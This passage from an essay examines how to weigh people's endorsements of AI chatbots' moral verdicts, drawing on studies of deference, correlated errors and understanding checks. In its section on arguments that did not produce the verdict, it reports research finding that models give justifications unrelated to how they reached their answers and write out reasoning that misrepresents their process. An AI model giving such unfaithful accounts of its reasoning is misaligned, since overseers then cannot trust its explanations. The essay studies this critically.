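Refusals are informative too. In this example, 24 people reject a right verdict and 40 reject a wrong one, so one refusal should lower your confidence that the verdict is right from 50% to 37.5%. An endorsement from someone who passed the checks changes your confidence by the same amount, but researchers can use refusals without checking anybody. A company that reports only how many users agreed with its chatbot leaves out some of the best evidence.

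Real weighers might do worse than these. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, people who talked to a rule-based chatbot judged more by rules than people who had no chatbot, by 0.77 standard deviations, and people who talked to a consequence-based chatbot judged more by consequences, by 0.67. Where rules and consequences favour opposite verdicts on the same act, at least one chatbot was arguing for the wrong verdict, yet both were persuasive. The experiment didn't separate weighers from deferrers, so we can't infer either group's rates from it. But it gives no reason to expect that people easily tell good moral arguments from bad ones on hard dilemmas.

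Researchers could measure the rates only on dilemmas whose answers they already know, and the same limit applies to checking an advisor's record. Listeners who accept 70% of right verdicts about promises may do no better than chance on verdicts about assisted dying.

### Why many endorsements can amount to one

We can multiply the odds from several weighers' endorsements only if the weighers' mistakes are independent. In that case, if one endorsement makes the odds 2.33 to 1, two would make them 5.4 to 1, and ten would make them nearly 5,000 to 1.

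Multiplying the ratios for sixty deferrers still gives 1, because each one's endorsement has a ratio of 1. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives the example of cheating in a logic exam. You look at the answers of three classmates who are equally good at logic, and find that Beth and Chad have one answer and Anna has another. The majority is a reason to go with Beth and Chad, unless you saw Chad copy from Beth. On Barnett's account, an opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from one you had already counted. So once you know what the AI recommended and that Paul believes whatever it recommends, hearing that Paul agrees tells you nothing new.

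The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that dependent opinions can count for something. As Barnett reports, she points out that Chad might have double-checked Beth's answer, or at least made sure she was good at logic before copying it. Either check would give his agreement some weight. Many people who use chatbots make similar checks. If someone accepts the AI's advice after looking it over for obvious faults, you have some evidence that it has none. If they accept it after testing the AI on other questions, you have some evidence that the AI is reliable, though that supports its other verdicts just as much as the one about the laptop. Sixty people who had all tried the same few easy questions would add little to what the first of them found.

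In *When experts disagree*, David Coady also argues, against Alvin Goldman, that dependent opinions can count. But their dispute is about people who rely on a source critically, so his argument doesn't apply to the deferrers in the example, who are as likely to accept a wrong verdict as a right one.

Weighers think for themselves, but they all read the same text. Another of Barnett's cases shows why this matters. Dawn tells the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, and millions of other people do it by how the birds strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time. If Dawn calls a chicken female and the millions call it male, you shouldn't be almost certain that it is male, because the millions all use the same method, and it may have gone wrong this time.

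The AI's argument could work like the strut. Suppose that each argument convinces either all the weighers or none of them, and that 70% of the arguments for right verdicts and 30% of those for wrong ones are convincing. Each weigher then accepts right and wrong verdicts as often as before, but forty weighers who agree give you no more evidence than one, so you should be 70% confident that they are right.

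The truth is presumably somewhere in between, since people notice different things in the same text. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Independent opinions?* (2013) distinguishes four notions of independence, and which one applies depends on how people influence each other and what evidence they share. Their encyclopedia entry, *Jury Theorems* (2021), describes mathematical results according to which many people judge better than one "in suitable circumstances". The circumstances are far from ideal when forty people read the same argument by one AI.

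You can't tell whether a verdict is right just by counting the people who endorse it. Although 76 people endorse a right verdict and only 60 endorse a wrong one, you would need to know in advance that these numbers held for the verdict in question. Agreement also varies with how obvious a verdict is and how well the AI writes, and this could easily change the count by more than 16.

Researchers could get a better second opinion by giving different people different arguments for the same verdict, or by looking at what the comparison group decided without the AI. Asking other chatbots is less useful. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short moral cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with one another on about 91% of judgments, slightly more than the 88% agreement among the people.

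The difference was larger for principles. On everyday cases of right and wrong, the principles two models chose overlapped by 0.69 on average, where 1 means identical choices, compared with 0.42 for two people. The models may agree about a verdict because it is right, but such similar reasons suggest they would also make similar mistakes.

Each of the three models also matched the majority of the human judges on 88% or 89% of the cases. This somewhat supports the models' verdicts, because the people judged the cases without seeing the models' answers. It supports the models' reasons less. Across the seven models that Machidon and colleagues tested, including weaker ones, the average overlap between a model's choice of principles and a person's was 0.35. The overlap between two people was 0.42, so the models' reasons may be only a little more unusual than a person's.

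### Good answers about a bad argument

When the AI's verdict is wrong, passing the checks shows only that the person has followed its reasoning, because someone can fully understand a bad argument but nobody can understand why a false verdict is true. In the example, half of the people who pass when the verdict is wrong are weighers who were convinced by a bad argument.

The checks might change some weighers' minds. Suppose the AI argues that you may take the $300 because promises within a family are informal. Someone who accepts this and then judges the babysitting case will see that the same reasoning would justify breaking your promise to babysit your niece on Saturday, and she may decide the argument is flawed. If a quarter of the weighers who would otherwise have passed the checks while accepting a wrong verdict rejected it for this reason, a pass would raise your confidence to about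 66% instead of 62.5%. So the new-case check may be worth using even for people whose understanding nobody doubts.

The people who pass may also be unlike everyone else. They are likely to be fluent, used to arguing and willing to spend an hour on the checks. People like Julie, who judge well but explain badly, would not be counted. If most of those who pass are recent graduates, their agreement may show only that the verdict appeals to recent graduates.

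One study should make us hesitate to assume that people who are good at philosophy, or at reasoning aloud, are better judges whose opinions we should prefer. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked professional philosophers and members of the public to analyse 12 moral scenarios, and 586 other people compared the answers in pairs. These raters did not prefer the philosophers' answers on any of five measures, such as picking out what mattered and reaching a clear conclusion. This is not strong evidence that philosophers judge no better, because the study compared only the best answer from each group to each scenario, and raters without training may not recognise a good analysis.

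### When the argument didn't produce the verdict

The checks test people on the argument the AI gave, which may not be the reason it reached its verdict. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including one about a broken promise. They used other AI models to sort the answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following society's rules, to universal principles.

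About half of human adults reason mostly at stage 4, where rules and social order matter most, but 86% of the models' answers were at stages 5 and 6. This barely changed with the dilemma or with how the researchers asked, and even the smallest model scored high. In some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, the researchers found "moral decoupling", where a model gives a higher-stage justification for a choice that better fits a lower stage. They suggest that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral reasoners without reasoning that way, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

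The evidence for this is weaker than the name suggests. A person who appeals to human dignity in every dilemma may still be thinking carefully about each one. Companies also train models to talk about rights and fairness, which is much of what the highest stages describe, as Kasat and colleagues acknowledge. Even the mismatch between stated reasons and choices is hard to interpret, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at the same stage can defend opposite choices. For most models, the two broadly agreed. Kasat and colleagues say they found a correlation but haven't proved what causes it.

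There are better grounds for the same worry. Kasat and colleagues cite research by Chen and others in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 often wrote out reasoning that did not reflect how they had reached their answers. Landes and colleagues told GPT-4o to write the arguments both for and against keeping the promise to your uncle, so neither argument was the source of a verdict.

None of this should trouble Ruth, because her reason for the verdict doesn't depend on how the AI reached it. But it matters to the hospital, which wants to know how the AI will judge the next case. If the AI's arguments have little to do with its verdicts, people who pass the checks have shown that it can write a convincing argument, but its next verdict may rest on something else.

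The researchers could find out more by giving the AI the same new cases as the participants, each in a separate conversation so that it can't see its earlier answers. An AI that judges by your uncle's reliance should say you may sell to the stranger once your uncle has released you. If it still says you must keep the promise, its argument doesn't explain its verdicts. Consistent answers wouldn't prove that the argument produced them, but they would make the argument a better guide to future verdicts. Kasat and colleagues propose a harder version of this test, using pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer recommends the wrong act.

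### What the AI leaves out

An argument can also be good but incomplete. Suppose you send the AI a long message about your finances, your uncle and your weekend plans, and mention that the laptop came from your employer when you started the job. The AI explains well why you should keep your promise but overlooks the possibility that the laptop isn't yours to sell. Participants who read only the AI's summary could still pass every check.

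In work presented at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Kilov and colleagues tested how well models notice what matters. In their first experiment, six models and some members of the public analysed 12 dilemmas from published collections. Raters judged every model at least as good as the public on all five measures.

The second experiment, which included philosophers, used 12 new scenarios. The researchers removed words that signal a moral problem and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. This time raters judged three of the six models worse than the public at picking out what mattered. A rough conversion of the published figures suggests that raters would choose the public's answer over Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 59% of the time, over Gemini 1.5 Flash's about 55% of the time, and over DeepSeek's about 53% of the time. The other three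 models, including GPT-4o, did about as well as the public. No model did significantly worse than the public at connecting reasons to the features it had picked out, or at reaching a conclusion from them.

These gaps are small and the models are old. Newer evidence is more favourable, and Seth Lazar worked on both studies. The marking guides that recent models wrote for Zhu and Lazar covered most of what philosophers' own guides covered, and added many relevant points. But a model's ordinary answer covers much less than its guide. GPT-5.4's guides included 88% of the philosophers' points, while its analyses of the dilemmas included 68%.

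Part of that gap comes from how the philosophers worded their points. When Zhu and Lazar had AI models reword the overly specific ones, average scores for ordinary answers rose from 71% to 89%. Still, people who ask for advice get the ordinary answer. Researchers would do well to ask the AI separately for everything that bears on the case, and to use whatever its ordinary answer left out as objections. This wouldn't catch what the AI missed altogether, and Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could do well on their test and still fail in messier settings.

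### Verdicts nobody can follow

Some correct verdicts might never pass the checks. Suppose the AI rightly recommends a new rule for allocating donor organs, and its argument depends on the effects on thousands of kinds of patients over several decades. Each member of the ethics committee can follow some of the steps, but none can see how the whole argument supports the rule. Members who weigh the reasons themselves would suspend judgment. Only those who defer to the AI would endorse the rule, and they would have endorsed the opposite rule if the AI had recommended it.

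If everyone fails the checks, the verdict may be wrong, the AI may have explained it badly, or the verdict may be too hard for us to understand. The hospital can partly rule out a bad explanation by asking for a better one. It could also have a different specialist check each part of the argument. That would catch faulty steps, but someone would still have to judge whether the steps together support the conclusion. Treating universal failure as proof that the verdict is wrong would mean rejecting the AI's advice in exactly the cases where its judgment might be better than ours.

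The remaining evidence is the AI's track record, which in ethics, unlike chess, covers only questions that people can judge for themselves. The most relevant record would be of verdicts that nobody could follow at first but people later understood. If most of those turned out to be right, the committee would have some reason to trust the next one. Such a record would take years to build, and it would not show whether the AI is right in cases where people never come to understand its verdict.

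Researchers can also study the AI itself instead of its listeners. A University of Alabama at Birmingham article describes a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Joshua May, a researcher there, with colleagues from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They argue that current tests don't prove that AI models are morally competent, and that such proof matters before anyone relies on a model to allocate organs. They think proof of competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, and that it would help establish public trust by showing how and why the model responds as it does to a moral scenario. But if a verdict were beyond human grasp, nobody could check why the model reached it.
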